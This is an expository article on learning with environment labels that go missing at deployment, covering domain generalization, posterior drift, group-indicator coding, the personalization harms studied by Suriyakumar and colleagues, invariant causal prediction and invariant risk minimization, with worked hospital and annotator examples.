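# Learning from environment labels that are missing at deployment

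## What the learner knows in training and at deployment

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a prediction rule to examples with known outcomes, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses or product reviews with star ratings. The examples usually come from several sources. A collection of X-rays may combine the archives of five hospitals, and whoever assembled it usually knows which hospital each image came from. The rule is then used on X-rays without hospital labels, often in a hospital that contributed nothing to the collection. Most researchers call this problem *domain generalization*. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, trace its first formulation to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, who wanted to automate the sorting of cells in flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing blood and other samples.

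A record of where each training example came from can help a model learn even if that record will be missing at deployment, but a common practice is to discard it before training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) criticized this practice using the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from the older NIST data, which was collected from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This also destroyed the evidence of which features of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next, which a model that will meet new writers could have used.

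### The setting and its notation

An *environment* is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Many papers call it a "domain". The usual example here is a hospital, but an environment can also be a camera, an annotator or a website. Each training example is a triple (x, y, e), where x is the input, such as an X-ray or a set of laboratory values, y is the outcome to predict, and e is the *environment label*, which identifies the example's source. At deployment the model receives only x.

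Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from hospitals, wildlife cameras, satellites and other sources, write the training data as a mixture:

P_train(x, y) = Σₑ qₑ Pₑ(x, y)

Here Pₑ is the distribution in environment e, and qₑ is the share of the training data from e. The deployment data are also a mixture, but with different weights.

*Pooled training* fits one model to all the pairs (x, y) and ignores e. It is called empirical risk minimization (ERM) because it looks for the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. Zhu and colleagues average within each environment and then across environments, so that a large hospital counts no more than a small one, whereas the simpler version counts every patient equally. Either way, the ideal result is the best single rule for an average environment, which may not resemble any actual environment.

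How much the missing label matters depends on where the model goes. The mildest case is a known environment with its label hidden: a patient comes from hospital A, A supplied training data, and the record that reaches the model does not name A. If the hospitals keep their training proportions, the best available prediction is then

P(y | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) P(y | x, e),

an average of the hospitals' own predictions, weighted by how probable each hospital is given the input. The model loses only what x fails to reveal about e.

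That loss can be tiny. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million observations from four American hospital systems to predict, before the laboratory result arrived, whether an antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. They fitted pooled models with and without an indicator for the hospital system and tested both on other patients from the same four systems. The median difference in AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one) was below 0.001, and they left the indicator out of the models they released. But AUROC measures only ranking. If resistance were uniformly higher in one system, an indicator could correct every probability there without changing the AUROC within that system, so the hospital system's identity may still carry information.

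In a *new mix*, every group in the deployment population was also present in training, but the proportions differ. A *group* is a set of examples that share a recorded attribute, such as sex, or both an attribute and an outcome. Koh and colleagues call this case subpopulation shift and usually score a model on its worst group, because a good average can hide a failure on a small group. They report a model that classified land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although both regions appeared in its training data. The training and test images also come from different years, so the dataset combines a new mix by region with a new environment by date, as real deployments often do.

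A *new environment* is one that supplied no training data. For example, one of the WILDS tasks trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and tests it on slides from another. Even if every test record were labelled "hospital C", the model could not use the label, because no training example had it. *Metadata*, which is information that describes an environment, may still be available for a new one. Where the environments are individual annotators, for example, Zhu and colleagues use facts such as an annotator's age.

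Researchers use different standards of success in a new environment. Zhu and colleagues treat the new environment as a random draw from a population of environments and aim for the lowest expected error. Arjovsky and colleagues aim for the lowest error in the worst environment of a large set that includes unobserved environments. These two standards can favour opposite rules.

Three other settings are closely related to this one. In domain adaptation, the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the target environment during training and can fit the model to that environment. In learning using privileged information, described by Vashist and Vapnik (2009) in *A new learning paradigm*, a teacher supplies extra information about the training examples that is unavailable at deployment, but the training and deployment examples come from the same distribution. *Learning Using Privileged Information*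 (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a pathologist's written report on a biopsy image, which helps the learner reach a good rule for images sooner. In a third, harder setting, the environment labels are missing during training too. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes this because clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata.

### What can differ between hospitals

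Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between environments, while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose one hospital treats older patients than another. Its X-rays show more lung damage, but any given X-ray implies the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) classifies differences in age, sex, diet and genetics as this kind of shift, which it calls population shift. Because the same prediction rule is correct in every environment, a new hospital causes problems only if its images are unlike those in the training data.

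*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts differences between scanners and imaging protocols as common causes of covariate shift. That is correct only if a given reading means the same thing whatever equipment produced it. *Entangled by Design* (2026) describes measurements, such as a blood panel, that combine the patient's true state with a systematic offset from the site's equipment. If one hospital's equipment reads one unit too high, a recorded 7 there would mean a true value of 6, while at a hospital with no offset it would mean 7, so the same input would call for different predictions.

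In this last situation, called *posterior drift*, P(y | x) itself differs between environments, and so does the best prediction for the same input. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) gives a stylised example of two hospitals that use the same automatic flag for sepsis. In both hospitals, the flag catches 90% of septic patients and wrongly marks 10% of the others. The prevalence of sepsis, inferred from the paper's numbers, is 30% in the first hospital and 70% in the second. A flagged patient therefore has sepsis with probability 0.27/0.34, or 79%, in the first and 0.63/0.66, or 95%, in the second. Whether the difference matters depends on the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats everyone above 50% would treat flagged patients in both hospitals, but one who waits for 90% would treat them only in the second.

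A *direct environment effect* is a difference in outcomes that remains after the relevant features are fixed. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) give the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. If hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, two patients with the same lungs can receive different diagnoses, and no choice of image features will remove the difference. *Causality matters in medical imaging* classifies such changes as annotation shift and warns that correcting for them may require experts to relabel part of the data, which is slow.

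Data alone may not separate a direct effect from other causes of posterior drift. In the sepsis example, flagged patients die more often at the second hospital. In one model, the whole gap comes from the flag's errors. More of the flagged patients there really have sepsis, and moving a septic patient from one hospital to the other would not change the patient's risk of death. In another model, the flag is accurate and the move itself raises mortality by 9.6 percentage points. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* shows that both models fit the same observations exactly. A larger sample would not determine which is correct, but an outside assumption about the flag or a better measurement of sepsis might.

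Posterior drift can also come from an *unstable feature*, one whose relation to the outcome changes between environments. Many papers call such features spurious, though the relation is real in the training environment. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts readmission with 88% accuracy in its own hospital and 62% in a partner hospital. The model relies on the day of the week, because the first hospital's weekend triage concentrated severe cases on those days. That hospital's data alone would not have exposed the problem, but adding data from a second hospital might have, if the environment labels were kept.

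### A worked example with two features

An invented example with several hospitals shows what a learner can and cannot learn from environment labels. Half of the patients in every hospital have pneumonia. The feature X1 records whether the X-ray shows a lung opacity, and it agrees with the outcome (opacity and pneumonia, or neither) in 75% of patients in every hospital. X2 records whether the image has the mark of a portable scanner. In hospital A, where staff take the portable scanner to the sickest patients, X2 agrees with the outcome in 90% of patients. In hospital B, it agrees in 80%. In a new hospital C, which uses its portable scanner for routine check-ups, it agrees in only 10%. Given the outcome, X1 and X2 are independent in every hospital. The training data include equal numbers of patients from A and B, enough that sampling error can be ignored.

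When the training data from A and B are pooled, X2 agrees with the outcome in 85% of patients. If X1 and X2 agree, the choice between them doesn't affect the prediction. They conflict in 3,250 of every 10,000 patients; X2 is right in 2,125 of these cases (0.85 × 0.25) and X1 in 1,125 (0.15 × 0.75). The pooled predictor therefore uses X2 in every conflict, so its predictions always match X2. Its accuracy is 85% in training but only 10% in C, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

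Adding the hospital's identity as an input does not change the yes-or-no predictions in C. When the two features disagree, X2 is right for 2,250 and wrong for 750 of every 10,000 patients in A, and right for 2,000 and wrong for 1,500 in B. The best rule in both hospitals is therefore to follow X2, and the model will follow X2 for a patient from C whether that patient is entered as belonging to A or to B. The identity does make the probabilities more accurate in A and B, the hospitals that supplied data. A patient with an opacity and no scanner mark has pneumonia with probability 25% in A and 43% in B. Both are below one half, so the model predicts no pneumonia in either case, but the probability for the same patient in C is 96%.

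A predictor that uses X1 alone scores 75% in every hospital, so it is safe to use in C. A predictor built with knowledge of C's rule would score 90% there by reversing how it uses the scanner mark.

Dropping X2, the scanner mark, can also lower accuracy at a new hospital. Suppose the new hospital is D, where X2 agrees with the outcome in 85% of patients. The pooled predictor is 85% accurate there, while X1 alone is 75% accurate. D is a new environment because it supplied no training data, even though its distribution matches an equal mix of A and B. No mix of A and B could produce C, because in every such mix X2 agrees with the outcome in 80% to 90% of patients.

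| Accuracy of the predictor | A (training) | B (training) | C (new) | D (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, which follows X2 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| Pooled training with hospital identity as an input | 90% | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| X1 alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The best rule for that hospital | 90% | 80% | 90% | 85% |

The environment labels show that the reliability of X2 changed from 90% to 80% between two hospitals while that of X1 stayed the same, which pooling hides, but they don't show how much X2 will change at the next hospital. Someone who wants the best average accuracy over new hospitals therefore has to guess how common hospitals like C are. If a fraction p of new hospitals resemble C and the rest resemble D, the pooled predictor averages (85 − 75p)%, compared with a constant 75% for X1, so pooling is better on average when p is below 2/15, or about 13%. For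 someone who cares about the worst hospital, X1 is the better of these two predictors as long as a hospital like C is possible.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error never rises as the predictor receives more information about the environment, from none to metadata to the full identity. This bears on the last row of the table. In C, the gap between the pooled rule and the hospital's own rule is eighty points. But the result compares ideal predictors for the whole population of environments. A learner that has data only from A and B cannot work out C's rule, even if it is told that the patient is in C.

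The percentages for A, B and C come from Colored MNIST, an image task built by Arjovsky and colleagues. They labelled each digit by whether it was below five and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the final label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Digit shape corresponds to the opacity, and colour to the scanner mark. Neural networks trained on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Both figures are somewhat higher than the 85% and 10% expected from colour alone, presumably because the networks memorised some training images and relied partly on shape. Networks trained on grey copies of the images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

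Researchers still use the design. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) keeps the changing colours and adds a rotation angle to each environment, so that the experimenters know what differs between environments because they chose the differences themselves. Researchers working with a hospital archive don't have that knowledge, and Koh and colleagues caution that robustness to synthetic shifts may not carry over to real ones.

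### Ways of using the label

The proposals for doing better than the pooled predictor differ in what they ask of e.

- The model can take the label, or membership in a recorded group, as an input, so that the prediction itself depends on it.
- The learner can compare environments and keep only the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them, which yields an *invariant predictor*.
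- The labels can identify the group on which the model does worst, and training can then concentrate on that group.
- A statistical model can estimate how much outcomes vary from one environment to another and average over that variation when it predicts for a new one.
- With enough labelled environments, the learner can find out how the inputs of a hospital relate to its best rule, and then infer the rule for a new hospital from its unlabelled inputs.
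- The designers can show the model the source of each example for most of training and withdraw it towards the end, so that the model learns to work without it.

A learner can also ignore the environment labels and pool the training data from all environments. Zhu and colleagues note that this baseline has proved hard to beat on the standard benchmarks.

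## Using group membership as an input feature

The most direct way to use a group or environment label is to give it to the model along with x. Without the label, the model must make the same prediction for all patients with the same x, even if their risks differ between groups. Adding the label lets it make a different prediction for each group. The groups may differ in biology, in their doctors' diagnostic criteria or in the equipment that measured x. The model can account for any of these differences without identifying the cause, as long as it has enough training examples from each group to estimate the risk.

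This argument is rigorous if data is unlimited. The best prediction for a patient with features x in group g is P(y | x, g), and a rule that uses it has the lowest possible error in every group. Knowing g therefore cannot hurt an ideal predictor, either on average or in any single group, but this is not guaranteed for models fitted to real data.

### A new mix of known groups

Suppose that at one particular x the risk of disease is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, and that x is equally common in both. The training data are 80% A and 20% B. A pooled model learns the average risk at x:

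0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

The model then goes to a population that is 20% A and 80% B, where the true rate at x is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

The pooled model still predicts 14%. A model that takes the group as an input predicts 10% for A and 30% for B, as before, and both predictions are still right.

The pooled prediction was also wrong for both groups in training, but the errors cancelled in the average. Its mean squared error is higher than that of the group-specific predictions by 0.0064 in the training mix and by 0.0208 in the new mix. As in the sepsis example, the practical harm depends on the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20% would treat nobody at this x using the pooled prediction, although four-fifths of the new patients have a risk of 30%.

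In general, the risk at x in the new population is

P_new(y | x) = Σ_g P_new(g | x) P(y | x, g),

and a new mix changes only the weights P_new(g | x). These depend on how common x is in each group as well as on the size of the groups. If x were twice as common in B as in A, the pooled model would predict 17% and the true rate in the new mix would be 28%. The formula also offers a partial repair when the deployment records omit the group. Someone who knows the new weights can correct the pooled prediction from 14% to 26%, which is then right on average but still wrong for each group.

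The group-conditioned model remains accurate only if the deployment record includes g, coded as it was in training, and the training data contain enough patients from each group near x. The risk for a given x and g must also be the same at deployment as in training. This last condition can fail at a new hospital even if all its patients belong to groups seen in training. For example, a model that takes sex as an input estimates the risk for women from those in the training hospitals, but women with the same x may have a different risk in the new one.

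The method fails altogether for patients from a new group C. Their risk at x could be 5% or 60%, and the data from A and B don't rule out either, but the model will usually still output a prediction.

### What a model returns for a group it has not seen

A regression cannot take "hospital A" as a number, so the modeller replaces the label with *indicator variables*, one per group, each equal to 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. This is also called one-hot encoding. In a logistic regression the result is

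log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βx + Σ_g γ_g · 1[group = g],

where p is the predicted risk. The weight γ_g moves the log-odds by the same amount at every x, so each group gets its own intercept while all groups share the slope β. If x matters more in some groups than in others, the modeller can add products of x and the indicators, which give each group its own slope. Going further, one can fit a separate model to each group, which allows any difference between groups but leaves each model with only its own group's data. Neural networks often use an *embedding*, a learned vector of numbers for each group, in place of a single weight.

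The prediction for a new group depends on how the modeller coded the old ones. Because the equation already has a general intercept α, one of the group indicators is redundant. Statisticians usually drop it, and the group it represented becomes the reference category. A patient from the new group C has a zero in every remaining indicator, so the model treats that patient as a member of the reference category. The prediction for C is 10% if A is the reference and 30% if B is, although the two models make the same predictions for A and B.

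If the modeller instead centres the intercepts so that they sum to zero, a row of zeros gives the average of the groups on the log-odds scale, about 18% here. Random intercepts are a more developed version of this idea. A modeller can also reserve an indicator or an embedding for values that appear later. No training example changes its weights, so they stay at their starting values, or at zero if a penalty on large weights keeps them there. If each group has its own model, C has none, and someone must choose one of the existing models or average them. Some software stops with an error when it meets an unknown value, which at least alerts the user.

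| Coding of the group | A | B | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, with A as reference | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Indicator, with B as reference | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Intercepts centred on their average | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Separate models, averaged by training share | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Reserved embedding with random starting values | 10% | 30% | arbitrary |

The model's performance on A and B gives no reason to prefer one row to another. In the earlier example of the opacity and the scanner mark, the model gave a patient from the new hospital the same wrong diagnosis whichever known hospital was entered.

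Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, measured how much an untrained embedding reduces accuracy. Their environments were annotators, people who label texts for sentiment, humour or hate speech and often disagree. The model learned an embedding for each annotator, and one experiment tested it on annotators who had supplied no training data. In all five datasets with many annotators, it was less accurate than a model given only the text. The difference was about one percentage point or less in four of them, but in the sentiment data accuracy fell from 43.9% to 40.8%. Writing the annotator's identification number into the text gave even lower accuracy, 38.6%.

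Using metadata about annotators may avoid this problem. A new annotator's ID number is not in the training data, but the training data does include the same types of metadata, such as age, home region and level of education. A model can use this metadata if annotators with similar descriptions label texts in similar ways.

### How much environment information can be worth

Zhu and colleagues work out how much such information can improve a predictor under posterior drift. They compare the lowest achievable error rates of three predictors: one given only x, one also given metadata m, and one also given the full environment e.

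- R_pool = average over x of [1 − max_k P(y = k | x)]
- R_meta = average over x and m of [1 − max_k P(y = k | x, m)]
- R_full = average over x and e of [1 − max_k P(y = k | x, e)]

Each formula computes the probability that the most probable label k is wrong. The earlier ordering, R_pool ≥ R_meta ≥ R_full, assumes that the metadata provide no further information about x and y once the environment is known.

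The size of the first gap depends on how often the metadata change the best label and how much accuracy each change adds. Let the margin γ(x, m) be the probability of the best label minus that of the second best, given x and m. If the pooled and informed rules predict the same label, the metadata add no accuracy. If they predict different labels, the pooled rule is less likely to be correct by at least the margin. The total gain is therefore at least the probability of disagreement times the average margin where the rules disagree, and at most the probability of disagreement. If the rules disagree in 10% of cases with an average margin of 0.4, the gain is between 4 and 10 percentage points.

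A simpler bound follows if the metadata matter often enough. Suppose that the margin is at least γ everywhere. Suppose also that two values of m, drawn independently from those that occur with the same x, call for different labels with probability at least ε. Then

R_pool − R_meta ≥ γε/2.

To see why, fix x and let π be the share of metadata values for which the pooled rule's label is the best one. The pooled rule picks an inferior label for the other 1 − π. Two random draws of m have different best labels with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π). The pooled rule therefore picks an inferior label at least half as often as two draws disagree, which is ε/2 on average over x. Each inferior label lowers the probability of being correct by at least γ. With a margin γ of 0.4 and a disagreement rate ε of 0.3, the best rule that uses the metadata is at least six percentage points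 more accurate than the pooled rule.

The gain is zero if a single rule gives the best label in every environment, a condition that Zhu and colleagues call a *universal Bayes classifier*. They argue that many image benchmarks meet this condition, since the correct label for a dog is the same in a photograph and a sketch, and that this explains why pooled training is so hard to beat on them. But even when the best label is the same in every environment, the probabilities can differ. In the example with risks of 10% and 30%, "no disease" is the more probable outcome in both groups, so the group label cannot reduce the error rate. It still corrects the probability for every patient, which matters to a doctor who uses a 20% threshold.

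Metadata can also help a model that is too simple to express the universal rule. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which x lies between 0 and 2 in one environment, with the outcome changing at 1, and between 4 and 6 in the other, with the outcome changing at 5. A single rule with several thresholds classifies both environments perfectly. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it misclassifies half of the smaller environment unless it also takes the environment as an input and can shift its threshold. This advantage disappears as the model becomes more flexible.

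These results all compare ideal predictors, and the bound γε/2 does not depend on the number of training environments. In this theory, a unique name for each environment counts as perfect metadata because it determines the environment, but a learner cannot use a name that was absent from training. The practical benefit depends on whether the learner can infer from a finite set of training environments how descriptions relate to prediction rules.

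### Tests on images and reviews

Zhu and colleagues tested this on three datasets by adding metadata to the input and otherwise training as usual. One dataset, PACS, contains images of seven categories, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles, tested on the fourth, and described each style in a few words, such as "a pencil sketch". A linear classifier made the predictions, using image features from large pretrained networks that they left unchanged. With a smaller version of the CLIP network, adding the description raised average accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4%. With the largest version, accuracy was 98.6% with or without the description. With another network family, DINOv2, the gains were 1.4 points for the small version and 0.2 for the large one.

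This fits the theory that when a universal rule exists, metadata help only simple models, but a model at 98.6% also has little room to improve. The pattern also doesn't fully hold in a third family, DINOv3, where the medium-sized network gained 2.7 points, more than the small one (1.6) or the large one (0.8). Because all images in a style share one description, a linear classifier can use it only to add a style-specific constant to each category's score. For the new style, the model must extrapolate these constants from the description's wording.

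The second test was to predict the star rating of Amazon product reviews from their text. Reviewers differ in how they use the stars, and their writing may give clues to these habits. The training data contained 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test data 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people. As metadata, the model received 20 more reviews by the same person, without their ratings, in place of the missing environment label. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4% on average, and from 55.1% to 56.4% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. The average gain is about the size of the variation between the pooled model's three runs, 1.1 points. However, the metadata also helped by 0.2 to 1.1 points in four further comparisons using simpler classifiers on frozen text features, so a small real gain is likely.

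### The 41-point gain on annotator sentiment

The effect was far larger in the third test. Annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, and about 40% of the labels conflicted. The pooled model predicted individual ratings with 49.1% accuracy. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 48.1%. It uses the annotators' identities in training to search for stable relations, but its only input at prediction is the sentence. A model given both the sentence and the annotator's demographic profile reached 90.5%.

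However, the model was predicting how annotators it had already seen in training would rate new sentences. Zhu and colleagues report 59,235 training ratings by 1,481 annotators and 1,419 test ratings by 878. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes the complete dataset as having 60,654 ratings by 1,481 annotators. The training and test ratings add up to that total, and the training set already includes every annotator, so all 878 test annotators must have supplied training data. Deng and colleagues confirm that, in their own split of the same data, the same annotators appear in both the training and test sets.

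The model may also have identified these people from their profiles. Each profile has twelve fields, including age, race, income, education, politics, living situation, and where the person grew up and lives now. Orlikowski and colleagues studied this possibility with only four attributes (age, gender, race and education). They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five rating tasks, one of which used the same sentiment data. For annotators present in training, the attributes improved predictions somewhat, but an identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number brought no further benefit. The attributes helped most for annotators whose combination of attributes was unique and brought no consistent gain for those with common profiles, so the model had apparently used them to recognise individuals.

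In the sentiment data, 86 annotators shared the most common four-attribute profile, and fewer than 86 had a unique profile. Adding eight more fields would give many more people a unique profile, though Zhu and colleagues don't report how many.

Recognizing individual annotators explains part of the 41-point gain, but perhaps not all of it. Always guessing an annotator's own most common rating gives 49.5%, no better than the pooled model. Deng and colleagues combined the sentence with learned embeddings of the annotator and of the annotator's past ratings. They reached 64.6% with the same type of language model as Zhu and colleagues, and 69.8% with their best one. By the first figure, knowing the person accounts for about 15 of the 41 points. The profile model may have used identity more effectively, since it trained for ten passes over the data instead of three and processed the profile together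 with the sentence. Even so, 90.5% is surprising for a subjective five-point scale with about 40 ratings per person, and the result needs replication.

In follow-up tests, Zhu and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained a small classifier on its output. With a linear classifier, adding the profile raised accuracy from 45.9% to 46.4%, so a simple tendency of some demographic groups to rate more harshly cannot explain much. With a small neural network, which can learn combinations of profile and sentence, adding the profile raised accuracy from 55.1% to 78.5%. The network could have memorised individual tastes or found real differences in how demographic groups read particular sentences.

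Tests on new annotators could separate these explanations, and existing tests favour memorisation. When Orlikowski and colleagues excluded the test annotators from training, the four attributes brought negligible gains on all five tasks. This result may not apply to the twelve-field profile, which contains more information, and they measured performance differently. But until someone tests that profile on new annotators, the 41-point gain supports conditioning only on environments seen in training. In the Amazon test, where every test reviewer was new, the gain was 1.2 points.

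Separate models also have limits when each environment has very little data. D3G, an earlier method, trains a separate output layer for each training environment and uses metadata to decide how much weight each layer gets in a prediction. It reached 54.2% on the sentiment data, which had 1,481 annotators with about 40 ratings each.

### When a group loses from its own label

Conditioning on group membership can make predictions worse for some groups, even when the groups are familiar and the labels are correct. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two minimal conditions for a model that uses self-reported group membership. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a generic model fitted without group attributes, and at least as accurate as those it would get by reporting a different group. If either condition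 fails for a group, its members would have reason to withhold or misstate their membership.

One example from Suriyakumar and colleagues is a screening model for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, fitted to 1,152 patients. Adding indicators for sex and age group reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These groups had only 123 and 49 members, so the model misclassified about three more patients in the first group and one more in the second. They report that such increases in error also occurred in the test data.

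This can happen without any sampling error. Suppose that all 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women and none of the 27 old men do. Without group attributes, the best model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. A linear model with one indicator for sex and one for age can add a fixed amount for being young and another for being female, but it cannot lower the score only for people who are both. The best such model classifies the other three groups correctly but labels all the young women as ill. The total falls to 24 errors, all of them among young women, whom the model without group attributes classified correctly. A separate indicator for each combination of sex and age would fix this. If the groups also differ in how x affects the outcome, the model also needs a separate slope for each group.

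Suriyakumar and colleagues then examined six clinical datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. In four of them, logistic regression with simple group indicators had a higher error rate for at least one group than their conditions allow, by a statistically significant margin. They used a significance level of 10% and compared four to six groups per dataset, so some of these findings could be due to chance. But the benefits were also doubtful, since the indicators reduced overall test error in only one of the six datasets.

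Separate models did better on average but worse for some groups. In the apnoea data, they lowered the test error by 7.0 points overall and by 21.7 points for the group that gained most, but raised it by 7.8 points for another group. In the largest dataset, with 25,366 patients, the worst-affected group's error rose by only 0.6 points. In the smallest, with 181 patients, the overall error fell by 2.6 points, but one group's error rose by 8.4. This fits the usual trade-off, in which separate models avoid forcing one pattern on all groups but need enough data from each.

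Another case involved predicting death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding indicators for sex and race lowered the overall error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Men in that category would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported any other race. The indicators lowered the error for Black women by 3.5 points, but the model was still wrong for 55.5% of them. A separate model for Black women cut that error by more than 30 points.

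The researchers split each dataset at random into training and test patients, so none of these losses involved a new hospital. The losses are also consistent with the proof that knowing the group cannot make an ideal predictor worse. They arise when a model is too rigid for the differences between groups, when a group has too little data, or when the modeller chooses between models by their overall accuracy. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend fitting a second model without the group attributes and comparing the two models on test data for each group. Any group that does worse with the group attributes can then receive the second model's predictions. If every affected group receives them, nobody in those groups needs to supply the attribute.

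## Keeping only the relations that hold in every environment

A learner can use the environment label only during training, to find which relations between features and outcome stay the same across environments, and build the predictor on those. The finished model takes only the features x, so it can run in a hospital that supplied no training data. A model that takes the environment label as an input would also need the label at prediction time.

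The argument for this approach comes from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) point out that if a set of features contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of the outcome given those features stays the same unless the way the outcome itself arises changes. There is no such guarantee for a feature that merely accompanies the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cows photographed in different countries. If 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% do in another's, the difference suggests that grass may be a poor clue for identifying cows in a third country.

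If the approach works, the predictor remains valid in environments unlike any in the training data. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a philosophical defence of the approach, adds that frequency is a poor guide to truth in general, since a language model's training text could endlessly repeat that Berlin is the capital of France. The paper recommends trusting what holds across different channels of information. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states in its work on text classification, the approach assumes that the unstable relations differ between the training environments while the useful ones stay the same.

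### Testing every subset of features

The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty one, test whether the outcome has the same relation to S in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the features that appear in every remaining subset.

In the linear version, a subset passes if the data are compatible with

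Y = μ + γ·X_S + ε,

where the intercept μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of X_S. A quick way to test this is to fit one regression to the pooled data and check whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others.

The third step gives the method its guarantee. Let S* be a set that truly satisfies the equation, such as the direct causes of Y, and let α be the error rate of each test. Then

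P(reported features ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. Whenever S* passes, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains nothing outside S*. With only one environment, the empty set always satisfies the condition, so the method reports nothing.

The method also reports nothing in the example of the opacity (X1) and the scanner mark (X2). Half of the patients in each hospital have pneumonia, so the empty set passes. X1 passes because it is right for 75% of patients in each hospital. X2 fails, and so does the pair. The empty set and {X1} have no features in common, so the method reports none. This caution suits someone who wants to make causal claims, but someone who only wants predictions can use the most accurate subset that passed, which is X1. If opacities were rarer in B (30% of patients instead of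 50%) but their relation to pneumonia stayed the same, the pneumonia rate there would be 40%. The empty set would then fail, and the method would report X1.

Peters and colleagues ran simulations in 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each. Their method kept the rate of false inclusions at or below its 5% target, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. It was less successful at finding the complete set of causes, doing best in 23 settings while LiNGAM did best in 54. Its main practical limit is that the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. For a dataset with 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first narrowed the candidates to ten per target gene and then tested subsets of at most three. The method is even harder to apply to an X-ray, because no subset of the pixels corresponds to "lung opacity".

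### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such inputs. A neural network computes a representation Φ(x), and a second function w, called the classifier, turns the representation into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective has two levels:

minimise Σₑ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every environment separately.

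The outer level minimizes prediction error, while the inner level excludes any representation whose best classifier differs between environments. For the usual losses, this means that the expected outcome for patients with the same Φ(x) must be the same in every environment.

IRM requires less than invariant causal prediction, because only the expected outcome has to match across environments. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, Y equals X1 plus noise, and the variance of the noise is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for X1 is 1 in both, so X1 satisfies IRM, but it would fail the test of Peters and colleagues because the residuals have unequal variances. A second feature, which is a consequence of Y, fails both requirements because its best coefficient in a regression on both features is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second.

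For the pneumonia example, let each feature be +1 if present and −1 if absent. The log-odds of pneumonia are then

- 1.10·X1 + 2.20·X2 in hospital A,
- 1.10·X1 + 1.39·X2 in hospital B.

If the representation includes both features, no single classifier is best in both hospitals, but if it includes only X1, a weight of 1.10 is best in both. A representation that carries no information also satisfies the constraint here, but the outer level excludes it because X1 gives better predictions.

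The exact problem is hard to solve, since every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction directly and w is a single number fixed at 1:

minimise Σₑ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope measures whether scaling all predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment e. If the slope is zero in every environment, a different multiplier would not lower the loss in any of them.

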